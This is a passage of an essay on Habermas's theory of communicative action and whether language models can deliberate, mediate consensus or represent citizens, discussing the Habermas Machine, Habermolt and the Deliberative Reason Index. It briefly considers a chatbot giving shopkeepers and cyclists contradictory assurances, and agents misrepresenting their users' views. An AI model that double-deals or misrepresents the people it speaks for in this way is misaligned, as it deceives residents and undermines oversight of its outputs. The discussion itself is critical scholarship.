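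Suppose the council's chatbot writes, "Closing the street would cut traffic by a third, it would be fair to everyone, and I worry about the children." On Monti's account, the claim about traffic is statistically related to the model's training texts but not connected to any actual street. The claim about fairness has no basis either, because the model does not live with anyone under the town's rules. The expression of worry results from the model's design, not from a feeling.

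Monti borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (what a speaker implicitly knows about a language) and performance (what the speaker does with it on a given occasion). Habermas extended the idea to communicative competence, the know-how people need to reach an understanding with others who share their world. Monti argues that a language model gives an impressive communicative performance without that competence, and calls it a "linguistic machine".

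Monti argues that such a machine cannot engage in communicative action. People who do so can let reasons change their opinions and also the rules they act on. If developers ban a word, by contrast, a chatbot can neither use it nor contest the ban and revise it. Its influence is therefore one-sided. A resident may come away convinced, but she cannot convince the chatbot in return, even if it writes that she has. (Monti goes on to warn of domination through language, a danger that depends on who controls the system.)

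The step about truth is the weakest, because most residents, like the model, know about ambulance times only from reading. Residents could in principle go and look, but a model connected to the council's traffic counters can check last Tuesday's figures, which few of them will ever do. The banned word is no longer a convincing example either, since current models can criticise their instructions and sometimes refuse to follow them. But their criticism changes nothing unless a developer acts on it, whereas a clerk with no power to change the council's rules can still resign over them.

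Monti has a better case on rightness. When a woman says it is fair to send the diverted traffic past her own house, her neighbours take notice because she will have to live with the noise. A chatbot can say the same thing without being affected by the traffic.

Monti's argument about sincerity assumes that language models have no inner states, which some philosophers dispute. A council could still use the logs to compare the chatbot's words with its conduct. It might find that the chatbot promised shopkeepers more trade but assured cyclists that trade didn't matter. That would expose double-dealing, but consistent logs would not show that the system believes what it writes.

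### A speaker with no concern for the better argument

If Monti is right, the chatbot's defect differs from the shopkeepers' because the chatbot doesn't care about anything. The shopkeepers care more about their parking spaces than about the argument, but a good enough argument might still persuade them.

If a council counts the chatbot as a participant, the motivation presupposition is therefore false, however good the chatbot's reasons are. If the council doesn't count it, the presupposition covers only the residents and may still hold. But then a resident alone with the chatbot has no other participant to discuss the plan with. She is thinking it through with help, and Habermas denies that this can justify a norm. In a passage that Monti quotes, he says that justification "requires that a real discourse be carried out", as opposed to a hypothetical one in somebody's head. Talking to the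 chatbot might prepare her well for the town hall meeting, but it could not replace the meeting.

The non-coercion presupposition depends much less on the speaker's motives. A model could block or distort arguments without wanting anything, just as a faulty sound desk could silence people with no clerk at the controls. A printed table of ambulance times has no concern for truth, but it can still give people a good reason to change their minds.

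The discussion loses a safeguard. A person who cares about the truth will sometimes withdraw a persuasive argument because she has noticed that it is bad. A system without that concern will do so only if its training produces the same behaviour in another way, and researchers need experiments to find out whether it does.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) reaches a conclusion close to Monti's without relying on Habermas. It argues that cooperative speakers have "discursive respect", roughly a concern to get things right for the person they are talking to. Present-day language models are incapable of this, so they cannot be cooperative speakers. On the paper's account, asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, so these models cannot assert anything.

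*Cooperative Speech* argues against the reply that models "quasi-assert" and that this might be close enough to assertion for practical purposes. It argues that quasi-assertion would require quasi-respect, which would have to be similar enough to respect to serve the same function, yet also be something a present-day model could have, and that nothing meets both conditions.

### Whether it matters who makes the argument

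That argument applies when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something, but people also offer reasons that listeners can check for themselves. If the pharmacist says that her supplier's lorry cannot turn in the back lane because the lane is three metres wide, anyone can check the width with a tape measure. The claim would be just as good if a chatbot had written it. But if she says that her older customers cannot manage the walk from the car park, the others have to rely on her knowing her customers. They could not rely on a chatbot in the same way, because it has no customers.

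The force of an argument depends on who makes it only to the extent that listeners have to trust the speaker rather than check the argument themselves. Most contributions to a consultation require both checking and trust.

Habermas holds that objections test the strength of an argument, so someone has to defend the argument and be able to give it up. A system that defends whatever it is instructed to defend, or concedes to anyone who pushes, gives the residents little information about which side is stronger. How the system behaves under criticism therefore matters whether or not it has a lifeworld (Habermas's term for the shared background of everyday life).

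Listeners cannot judge a system's good faith from its manner. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) used Habermas's theory to compare human and model-written counter-arguments, looking for signs of intentions such as conveying knowledge, building trust or signalling similarity. Crowdsourced readers found the model-written ones more agreeable and consistently preferred them. An agreeable manner is some evidence of good faith in a neighbour, but in a model it may be evidence only of training on what people like to read.

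### Human arguments at second hand

Monti allows language models only what he calls derivative competence, which depends on the validity claims that people raised in the training texts. This suggests a more modest role for a chatbot, as a carrier of human arguments. A book also carries its author's arguments without participating in the discussion, and we don't usually think less of the arguments for that reason.

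*Stop saying LLM* (2025) offers support for a strong version of this idea. It replies to critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only repeat patterns of words. It argues that the training texts contain discourse, which societies shape by settling what people can say, who may say it and under what conditions, so a model that learns from these texts picks up more than surface patterns. The paper treats this as grounds for caution, because a system that works at the level of discourse could affect how societies produce and justify their social order.

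The carrier view fits best when a model summarises what people have said. If the council's model reports the pharmacist's objection, the claim is still hers, and a resident who doubts it can ask her about it. The view fits less well when a chatbot builds a case for the closure from thousands of texts, because none of the writers would recognise that case as their own and defend it. It doesn't fit when the model produces a new argument, because the model is then not carrying anyone's argument.

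A resident can solve this problem by presenting the argument at the town hall in her own name and taking questions on it. The argument then has a participant to defend it, wherever she found it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly holds that a model's outputs can enter communication, where people interpret them and respond, but that others must be able to hold a participant to shared standards of correctness. A council could apply this by allowing chatbot arguments into the public discussion only when a resident sponsors them.

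Monti would like chatbots to show which training sources most influenced a statement, and how. This would treat the user as someone who is owed an explanation, though he thinks it would still fall short of dialogue between equals. He also warns against explanations that only imitate the usual form of one.

A chatbot's explanation is probably useful only if it points to something outside the conversation that people can check. If the chatbot cites the council's traffic survey, a resident can read the survey, which helps her even if it played no part in producing the chatbot's sentence. She has no way to check a fluent account of how the chatbot weighed the evidence.

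### Replies from function and from other theories of meaning

A functionalist would object to Monti that something counts as a participant because of the part it plays in the exchange. On this view, a system that gives reasons, responds to objections and withdraws refuted claims seems to honour the guarantee in Habermas's validity claims, so it is unclear what a lifeworld would add. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) leans towards this view, arguing that models communicate well enough to justify studying them within a framework of human-machine communication. But it also argues that treating humans and models as interchangeable draws attention away from how people's own use of language is changing.

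The functionalist reply deals well with the demand for experience of the world, but less well with the word "guarantee". A councillor who assures the pharmacist that deliveries will continue loses her trust, and perhaps his seat, if they stop. Designers could create similar consequences by keeping a public record of what the chatbot told people and making the council answer for it. That would be an improvement, but the participant in the argument would then be the council, with the chatbot speaking on its behalf.

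Other critics reject Habermas's picture of communication altogether. For the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, his long-standing opponent, communication is a system that continues as one message prompts another, and *Asymmetric Communication* points out that this can happen without a human subject on both sides. On this view, a chatbot communicates as much as a person does. But this description also fits a rumour, because it covers how messages circulate and ignores whether anyone has grounds for them. It lets a chatbot participate by leaving out those grounds, which are what made participation worthwhile.

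The American philosopher Richard Rorty denied that everyday claims aspire to universal validity. He thought people only justify themselves to particular audiences. If he was right, a chatbot that satisfies the residents of one town may seem to have done all that a human speaker can. Monti finds some merit in this criticism but replies that the case against language models rests on the speaker's relations to the world and to other people, and does not require universal validity. The reply is fair, but a follower of Rorty could still ask why those relations matter once the audience is satisfied. The best answer is that audiences are sometimes wrong, and when they find out, they need someone to go back to.

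### Sending an agent instead

Some proposals have models argue in citizens' place. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) takes up an idea César Hidalgo introduced in 2018, in which a computational agent would help each citizen express preferences more often and in more detail than occasional votes for representatives or bundles of policies allow. Augmented democracy would fall between representative and direct democracy.

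In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge an agent that represents a person by its effect on the group's decision. The agent need not copy the person's words, as long as the process ends with an outcome worth the same to the people involved. They measure misrepresentation as the largest gap, across the procedures and valuations in question, between the expected value of the outcome when the people take part themselves and its expected value when agents are substituted.

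Jarrett and colleagues used records of 2,290 participants from the Habermas Machine project to test whether a language model could critique a draft statement on a given participant's behalf. They fine-tuned two Chinchilla models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques. When the models' critiques replaced one person's or the whole group's, another model predicted little or no drop in agreement with the revised statements.

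The critiques are less reassuring. One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. Writing for the same person, the smaller model only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance, while the larger model mentioned people leaving. Jarrett and colleagues also found that replacing a single critique made little difference, probably because the mediator disregards outlying critiques. An agent can therefore pass the test partly because the person it replaces had little influence. If so, the old man with the bench would have little influence at the critique stage, which was his best chance.

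For Habermas, nobody else can give a person's "yes" or "no", so equal outcomes are not enough. In the passages Monti quotes, Habermas says that people can know they have become convinced together only by going through the process together, and that everyone must be free to take a position on the claims. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that the pharmacist would accept a weekend closure if lorries could come before ten. She still hasn't accepted it or heard the others' reasons, and she will have nothing to tell them if they ask why she agreed.

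Taken strictly, this would also rule out elected councils, which Habermas did not want to abolish. A councillor says "yes" for thousands of people, but she can hear an argument, change her mind and explain the change to voters, who can remove her. Jarrett and colleagues train their agents to simulate and improve procedures, and say they do not advocate using the agents as substitutes for human accountability.

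### Agents in use

The public platform in *Habermolt* lets agents act for absent people and is meant to keep those agents under their users' control. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins open discussions on its own at set intervals. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks the proposed statements. Users can edit or withdraw anything afterwards, and a weekly email flags something the agent did that may have misrepresented them.

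Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. When somebody adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every absent participant's ranking until their agent moves it. This default placement is a sensible way to keep an election running, but Habermas could not count it as anyone's position.

The agents also tended to write alike. Opinions they wrote unaided had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means the same content. The average was 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unaided opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes about the user did not make the opinions more distinctive. Apparent agreement among many citizens may therefore be partly repeated output from one kind of model.

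Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people to compare three ways of deciding how to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. On a ten-point scale, participants gave an average of 7.6 to speaking for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 to having an agent interview them and then speak for them, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget. Their preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points when they spoke and 13.9 when an agent did. The difference is small, and some of the movement may come from answering the same question twice, but preferences shifted more when people spoke for themselves, as Habermas would expect.

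In a further 5,947 discussions with simulated citizens, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the agents' instructions. Agents pulled the final budget closer to their citizen's preference when they wrote more, cooperated less or spoke later. Arguing analytically rather than with personal stories and emotional appeals made no significant difference. Some of this influence may be legitimate, since a longer message can contain more reasons and a late speaker can answer everyone else. Still, a resident whose agent is brief and cooperative would have less influence on the budget for reasons unrelated to the merits of her case.

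Such agents may not even respond to one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) studied persona agents, models instructed to speak as a particular citizen. Groups of six debated Korean policy questions for three rounds, and many agents changed sides. The team then repeated the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. With five of the six models, the groups' final positions were, on average, nearly the same as in the original debates.

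Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of people who took part in a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors was 59.3 per cent before the three-day session and 59.2 per cent after. With all six models, the simulated groups ended with a majority for stopping construction.

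Another test gave each agent one argument against its position and varied how the argument was labelled. Between 81 and 93 per cent of agents changed sides when the label presented the argument as their own earlier contribution. In every model, fewer changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. Whatever the reason, the argument's persuasiveness depended on who appeared to have made it.

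In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) would keep models out of this role altogether. They want AI to make it easier for people to take part, without replacing human choice with machine judgement.

### Measuring whether a group reasons together

In Jang and colleagues' debates, the agents' failure to listen did not show in their scores for respect and for responding to others. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on both as groups in which somebody did. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, therefore goes beyond the quality of the talk and uses the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), a measure from political science.

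The DRI measures how consistently a group's agreement on considerations matches its agreement on policies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements such as "deliveries matter more than quiet", and rank a shorter list of policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate two Spearman correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. One correlation, c, compares the pair's ratings of the considerations, and the other, p, compares their policy rankings. With n people there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

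DRI = 1 − (2/N) × the sum of |c − p| over all pairs.

If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 on considerations and 0.1 on policies, the gap is 0.5 and their index is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. They see the issue in much the same way but want different policies, and nothing in their ratings explains why. A shopkeeper and a cyclist with correlations of −0.4 on both would score 1, because they disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the considerations.

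The index thus gives a high score to a group that understands its disagreements, even if the group reaches no consensus. But the score does not show whether reasons, fear or flattery brought the two correlations together. Five identical people would also score 1 without reconciling anything, so Flechtner measures diversity as well.

The study covers 1,980 runs, each with five model agents. It used 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, 11 model configurations from five leading developers (including two that mixed models from different developers), and three conditions, and ran each combination five times. In one condition the agents only answered the survey twice. In the other two they also discussed the topic for two rounds, given either a bare instruction to deliberate or a fuller one that asked for respect, reasons and attention to the common good. *Can LLMs deliberate?* presents the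 same experiment as an open benchmark called DelibSim.

| Measure | Models, fuller instruction | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality | 2.94 (both instructions) | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.51 | 18.78 |
| Diversity after discussion | 6.77 | 17.57 |

AQuA, an automated scorer, rated discourse quality, which covers features such as justification, respect and engagement with others. Models and people scored nearly the same, and the models' scores varied much less.

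The gain in DRI was less than a third of the human gain. A permutation test detected it, but its confidence interval, from −0.004 to 0.076, just includes zero. With the bare instruction, the gain was even smaller and could easily be zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on what to do with an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Scores fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that models do better on practical questions than on contested ethical ones, although 12 topics are only enough to suggest this.

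Diversity is the average distance between participants' survey answers. The model groups started with about a third of the human groups' diversity, and even groups that mixed models from different developers reached a diversity of only about 9.5. People's answers converged as they talked, while the models' answers diverged slightly. The low starting point is the more important finding, because a group with so little diversity has hardly any room to converge. Most of the model groups also used a single model configuration and one set of instructions, so they were not composed as a citizens' assembly would be.

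Flechtner ran a pilot to test whether more varied agents would do better. For three topics, a program sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their ratings of the considerations, and a model turned each cluster into a written viewpoint for one agent. Across 60 discussions with two models, starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. The DRI did not improve, and its change of −0.058 could be chance. Agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, but agreement on policies barely moved (−0.008). In human assemblies on these topics, agreement rose by 0.077 on considerations and 0.104 on policies.

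Flechtner reads this as a sign that models adjust their values to fit their policies, whereas people do the reverse. The averages don't establish that, since they show only which kind of agreement grew. The instructions also told each agent to adopt its viewpoint consistently, which is an odd requirement in a test of open-mindedness. Each cluster got one seat regardless of its size, so on energy policy a cluster of one person counted as much as a cluster of 14. This helps explain why the agents were more diverse than the people.

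Single models show a similar shortfall. Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), whose results Flechtner reports, gave DRI surveys to 54 language models and compared them with 526 people who had finished deliberating, across 24 cases. The models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34, and people did better in 19 cases. But people consistently outperformed only 23 of the models. The rest scored about the same as people on average, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. The models also had not seen any of the discussions that the people had just taken part in.

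Flechtner tested models from late 2025 that had no special training, and accepts that other training or hybrid arrangements might change the result. The more important limit is that the models deliberated only with each other. The experiment is good evidence against replacing an assembly with five agents, but it cannot show what happens when people use a model to summarise, mediate or prepare their own arguments. Researchers could find out by giving the same survey to groups of residents who deliberate with a model and groups who deliberate without one.

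## The case that machine-drafted consensus is not reasoned agreement

In the Habermas Machine, people supply the opinions, and language models only draft statements and predict which ones the group will endorse. Several critics object to this design, arguing that a system built to find wording people will endorse can succeed without convincing anyone. Their objection would hold even if language models had beliefs and belonged to the community.

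Suppose the machine drafts this statement for the town: "We support closing the high street to cars at weekends, with deliveries before ten." Most residents endorse it. A mother does so because the accident figures persuaded her, and a shopkeeper because he expects the council to close the street all week otherwise. A third resident likes the tone and has not thought about deliveries. All three are counted equally in the endorsement figure, whatever their reasons.

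### Two kinds of agreement

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, Habermas distinguishes *Einverständnis* from *Vereinbarung*. *Einverständnis* is agreement based on reasons that convince everyone in the same way. The mother and the shopkeeper would have reached it if the accident figures had persuaded him too. *Vereinbarung* is a bargain that each side accepts for its own reasons.

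Habermas thinks people may bargain when their interests conflict and no argument can show that one interest serves everybody. The deal should leave each party better off than no deal would, and it should prevent free riding and exploitation. The rules of the bargaining also need a justification that everyone could accept, so argument still has a role.

A council could therefore properly act on a bargain, but it would be wrong to report the bargain as the residents' shared conclusion that weekend closure is right. The difference also affects how long the agreement lasts. The shopkeeper has a reason to withdraw as soon as the council gives up the idea of a full closure, whereas the mother's reason holds as long as the figures do. The shopkeeper's terms also depend on what the council could do to him, which is a different kind of force from the better argument.

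The machine's designers have something looser in mind than either kind of agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep beliefs. The shopkeeper can accept in this sense that the high street matters to the whole town without changing his mind or giving anything up.

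Some organisers say which kind of agreement they want. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes an online deliberation with 44 tables of ten people. An AI system showed transcripts, summarised and reminded quiet people to speak. Each table had to find something everyone could live with, which Tang calls "Consent, if not consensus". *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists consensus, compromise and acquiescence to difference as separate kinds of agreement. It also raises the question of whether the participants themselves recognise an agreement as legitimate, which an endorsement score does not measure.

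### Consensus as an aim and as a product

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, grants that AI can benefit deliberation but warns that a consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the system's implicit idea of rationality. As Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discourse and does not ask anyone to structure deliberation so that it ends in consensus.

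Palomo Hernández gives a fuller version of this reading, drawing on the political theorist Patchen Markell. People who argue have to be open to agreeing, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way. But they can be open to agreement and still disagree at the end, without the discussion having failed. Palomo Hernández cites a 2022 article in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" and grants political decisions only a presumption of rationality, so people can always reopen them.

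This reading slightly understates how much agreement matters to Habermas, who wrote in *The Theory of Communicative Action* that reaching understanding is the inherent purpose of human speech. But he meant understanding reached through reasons. Just as a student does not come to understand a proof by copying out its last line, a group does not come to agree for good reasons by receiving a text that happens to suit everyone. Volpe's objection depends only on this weaker claim.

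Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine cannot end a discussion by finding that the two sides are irreconcilable, because producing no agreement would count as a failure. This is true of the version the team tested, but the design is easy to change. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the system highlight disagreements. Tessler and colleagues likewise suggest statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later meeting.

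Even with a new prompt, however, the machine would still pick the draft description of the disagreement that people were likely to endorse most. The shopkeepers may prefer a description that makes the cyclists' case sound weak, and the cyclists may prefer the reverse. The machine could therefore choose one that states neither case strongly enough to bother the other side.

### Four turns at the keyboard

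Palomo Hernández counts four steps for each participant, who writes twice and evaluates the machine's writing twice. Participants work alone, and the machine does everything between these steps. Palomo Hernández compares this to factory automation, which splits a complex job into pieces and leaves people with the simple ones. Because participants don't have to defend a view to another person, they get no practice at doing so.

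The team also supplied the questions. It wrote some examples, used a language model to generate more, and removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. One example asked whether it would be a good idea "to further increase taxes for corporations", where "further" may suggest that taxes have already gone up a lot. In Habermas's view of the public sphere, people can challenge any topic and any procedure. Palomo Hernández admits that a group could bring its own question to the machine, so this objection applies to the experiments more than to the tool. Even then, a resident who thinks the real problem is bus fares has no good way to say so in a critique of a draft about closing a street.

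The most important of these criticisms, made by Palomo Hernández, is that the machine treats people's preferences as formed outside the process and tries to satisfy them, whereas deliberation should give people room to ask what they ought to prefer. He calls its idea of fairness utilitarian. That label suits a 2022 predecessor better, because it could choose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, while the Habermas Machine combines rankings of the statements.

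Preferences can also change during the process, since people write critiques after reading the first draft and may have changed their minds by then. But within a round, the machine works from the opinions people have already written. Suppose one draft opens with the ambulance delays, which most residents would dislike reading about but would find convincing after a few days' thought. That draft will probably lose the simulated election to one that is more comfortable to read. The reward model learned from judgements people made soon after reading a statement, so it could favour an argument that persuades people at once but had no way to learn which arguments persuade them slowly.

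### What an endorsement measures

Writing in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects to using agreement and endorsement as the main measures of success, because participants may have found a compromise on wording that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved. Sætra adds that people may judge a machine's proposal differently from an identical one by a human because they think the machine has no strategic motives. If so, part of an endorsement score reflects who people think wrote the text.

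Flechtner calls the Habermas Machine's results "underdetermined" because the rankings would look the same whether participants had taken in one another's reasons and reached common ground or the machine had found a framing that everyone considered acceptable. Flechtner suggests that a survey like the one behind the Deliberative Reason Index could help distinguish these two explanations.

A made-up example shows how. For two people, the index is 1 − 2|c − p|, where c and p measure their agreement on considerations and on policies. The mother and the shopkeeper take the survey before the process and again afterwards:

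| | Considerations (c) | Policies (p) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| After, if only the wording won them over | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| After, if they came to share reasons | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Their agreement on policy rises by the same amount either way, so both might endorse the weekend closure equally strongly. The index rises only if they also come to see the considerations similarly. A bargain would look like the middle row, since the shopkeeper would support the same plan while still caring mostly about parking. The index can help to identify Einverständnis, but it cannot be used to distinguish a fair bargain from pleasant wording. It could also be misleading if someone picked a policy first and adjusted the considerations to match.

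Flechtner also doubts that the Habermas Machine can predict people's rankings, because language models do poorly when they answer the index's survey themselves, which involves ranking policies. This argument is weaker, because answering the survey and predicting people's rankings are different tasks, and the machine used a reward model trained specially for prediction. Its predictions may still be wrong, but the survey results are not good evidence that they are.

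Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, raise the possibility that people endorse generated statements because the statements are vague enough to hide disagreement. In a test by Dong and colleagues, more ambiguous statements did not win over opponents, which is evidence that vagueness does not fully explain why people endorse the Habermas Machine's statements. But people can also support a clear statement for incompatible reasons, as they do with the weekend closure.

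*Habermolt* provides some evidence about statements that are clear but say little. It compares ten ways of producing a single statement from each of ten deliberations among AI representatives. Two language models, acting as judges, estimated how often each user's agent would prefer a statement to a plain summary by one model, and scored from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it. A score of 2 means the statement gives a direction without specifics.

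| Method | Preferred to the plain summary (judge 1, judge 2) | Actionability (judge 1, judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

The paper concludes that statements which represent the group well tend to be hard to act on. The most representative method produced statements with few specifics, but the judges disagreed sharply about the specific statements. The first judge predicted that most agents would reject them, while the second rated them almost as representative as the others. By the second judge's ratings, then, the trade-off is small. The study covered ten deliberations and used no human judges, so it is too early to conclude that people must choose between a statement that represents them and one specific enough to act on.

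Tessler and colleagues also concede that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might lead to short, bland statements with little substance, though the original statements were informative in groups of up to five.

### The designers' replies

Participants do write reasons, and then critique the statements the machine drafts from them. A shopkeeper can therefore learn the mother's accident figures from a draft even though the two never meet. In surveys after the original experiments, participants frequently said they had learned about other viewpoints and the issue itself. This counts against describing the process as mere vote-counting, because people in a poll have no comparable chance to learn why others disagree.

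The designers can also point out that people changed their positions and that groups ended up less divided. Palomo Hernández replies that participants did not argue with one another, so argument between peers cannot explain those changes, and attributes them to the machine's "imposition of a potential agreement". That goes too far, because participants could rate any draft badly and a reason keeps its force when a machine relays it. But the shift in positions does not prove the designers' case either, since people who deferred to the machine or settled for a compromise might have moved in the same direction.

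This problem is even harder in *Habermolt*. When users correct what their agent wrote, the platform cannot distinguish a misrepresentation by the agent from a change of mind by the user. *Habermolt* suggests asking users which of the two happened. Asking people directly would also help with mediated groups. The council could ask everyone who endorsed the weekend closure to explain why in a sentence, then check how far the answers overlap. People do not always know their own reasons, but the council would still learn more from their answers than from the endorsement figure.

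Tessler and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether a good proposal requires trust and empathy between participants, and whether people will keep accepting proposals made without them. They also argue that a fair comparison between a meeting and an AI mediator should include everyone a decision affects, not only the participants.

Their best reply is that the machine's statement does not have to end the discussion. Tessler and colleagues describe its outputs as proposals that people can criticise, refine, approve or reject, and say the system is not meant to produce binding policies on its own. If the weekend closure is only the first item at next month's town meeting, nobody needs to have reached Einverständnis yet. At the meeting, the shopkeeper can explain that he only signed because he feared something worse, and the mother can show him the figures.

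This reply answers most of the complaint that the machine makes agreement final, provided the council actually holds the meeting. If the council instead votes the following week and cites 80 per cent endorsement, the draft will have been used to end the debate, whatever the machine's designers intended. The objection to endorsement as a measure still applies either way, because the score that the machine maximises leaves out benefits such as learning, changing one's mind and going on to argue.

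### Models as helpers only

Some critics conclude that language models should help people argue but should never decide the outcome or declare the argument over. Lazar and Manuali base this view on what a defeated minority can reasonably accept. A resident who loses a majority vote can see how she lost, and anyone can repeat the count. If a language model produced the winning consensus, she cannot inspect how the model reached it, and running it again might give a different result. Lazar and Manuali say procedures for settling conflicts of interest must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that language models do not meet this standard.

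This argument only partly applies to the Habermas Machine, whose participants rank the final drafts themselves under a published voting rule. Anyone could recount those rankings, but it is hard to check why the machine wrote those drafts and not others.

Lazar and Manuali then distinguish, as Habermas does, between the formal and informal public spheres. The formal sphere consists of official bodies that debate and decide, such as parliaments and councils. The informal sphere includes everything from newspapers to pub conversations, where people learn about issues, form opinions and hold officials to account. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions, but in the informal sphere they see promise in models that translate, simplify official information, moderate content or help people navigate online content. They would also welcome some of the new deliberation platforms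 there, as long as nobody uses them to settle disagreements.

Lazar and Manuali also give a reason to distrust good experimental results. Participants in these experiments calmly discuss, without manipulation, questions that mostly do not affect them directly. Lazar and Manuali think this is about as close to Habermas's ideal speech situation as is feasible in practice, and that almost any method would look good under those conditions. A town deciding what to do with its own parking spaces would not have them.

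The division between the formal and informal spheres is least helpful for public consultations, which exist to carry opinion from one to the other. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp. They think models could eventually summarise submissions well enough to be useful, but a summary that councillors base their votes on is already part of a formal decision.

Flechtner distinguishes tools from epistemic agents by how people treat a model's output. A model is a tool if people use its output as material for their own reasoning and keep the authority to judge what counts as a good reason. It is an epistemic agent if they treat its output as a position that already carries weight in the discussion. Flechtner accepts models as tools for translating, organising meetings, bringing together information, prompting people to consider what they had missed, and helping moderators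 spot breaches of procedure. A warning sign is that users start trying to argue with the model or convince it.

This is a sensible test, but it depends on the user's attitude, which neither the designers nor the council can fully control. One resident may read a group statement as a rough draft, while her neighbour reads it as the verdict of an impartial expert. The warning sign is also ambiguous, because someone who writes "you have left out deliveries" in a critique might be trying to persuade the machine or correcting it as one would correct a typist.

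Audrey Tang compares handing deliberation over to AI with sending a robot to the gym. The robot can lift a great deal, but the person who sent it gains no muscle. Tang has made this comparison about the Habermas Machine, but it fits *Habermolt* much better, since the agents there can argue while their users are away. Participants in the Habermas Machine still write their own opinions and critiques, so they get some practice. But they don't have to answer another person, which the comparison suggests is the most demanding part of deliberation.

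Who needs to do the reasoning depends on what a consultation is for. A council that wants to know where delivery lorries can turn mostly needs the right answer, and it matters less who works it out. But if it wants residents to accept a closure because they see why it is justified, the residents have to do the reasoning themselves.

### Who writes the options

A tool that drafts the text people vote on is hard to place on either side of this line. People decide in the sense that they cast all the votes, but they can vote only on what the tool has written.

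In the worked election among five residents, weekend closure beat both full closure and no closure by three votes to two. If the machine had never drafted the weekend option, full closure would have beaten no closure, also by three to two. The vote would still have been free and correctly counted, but the town would have got a plan that three of the five residents liked less than weekend closure, an option they would never have seen.

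Tessler and colleagues report that the original machine had no special mechanism to make its drafts diverse or representative, beyond preventing exact duplicates. They recognise that voters can feel poorly represented by the candidates even in a fair election. A critique might bring a missing option into the second round, but only if someone thinks of it and the machine includes it in a new draft.

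Human officials have this power too, because a clerk who drafts a motion decides what the councillors will argue about first. Councils deal with this by letting members propose amendments or reject the motion. In the Habermas Machine, one draft would still win even if participants rated them all poorly. The machine's power would be much closer to the clerk's if the ballot included "none of these" and any resident could propose a rival text.

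Zaghouani proposes a more elaborate set of controls, which nobody has tested yet. The system would first map the range of contributions without drafting any consensus. It would then write candidate statements, each of which must include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the remaining conflicts of value. Participants could see which contributions lay behind each clause. The system would test these links by removing a contribution, rewriting the clause and checking whether it changed. People would have to ratify the final text, and a facilitator could veto it. If enough participants objected, perhaps 20 per cent, the group would have to reconsider.

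The system would choose between drafts by calculating

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure.

Coverage measures how well a draft reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it omits important criticisms. The Greek letters are weights that add up to 1. Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1. A popular draft scores 0.9 for endorsement, 0.6 for coverage, 0.3 for diversity and 0.5 for erasure, while a more inclusive draft scores 0.75, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With equal weights, the inclusive draft wins by 0.54 to 0.33. If endorsement has a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the popular draft wins by 0.79 to 0.71.

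Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide which draft wins. Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for the weights beforehand, which is better than leaving the weights to an engineer. But the scores depend on how similar the texts are, and a clause that dismisses the pharmacist's worry about deliveries may look similar to one that takes it seriously, since both are about deliveries.

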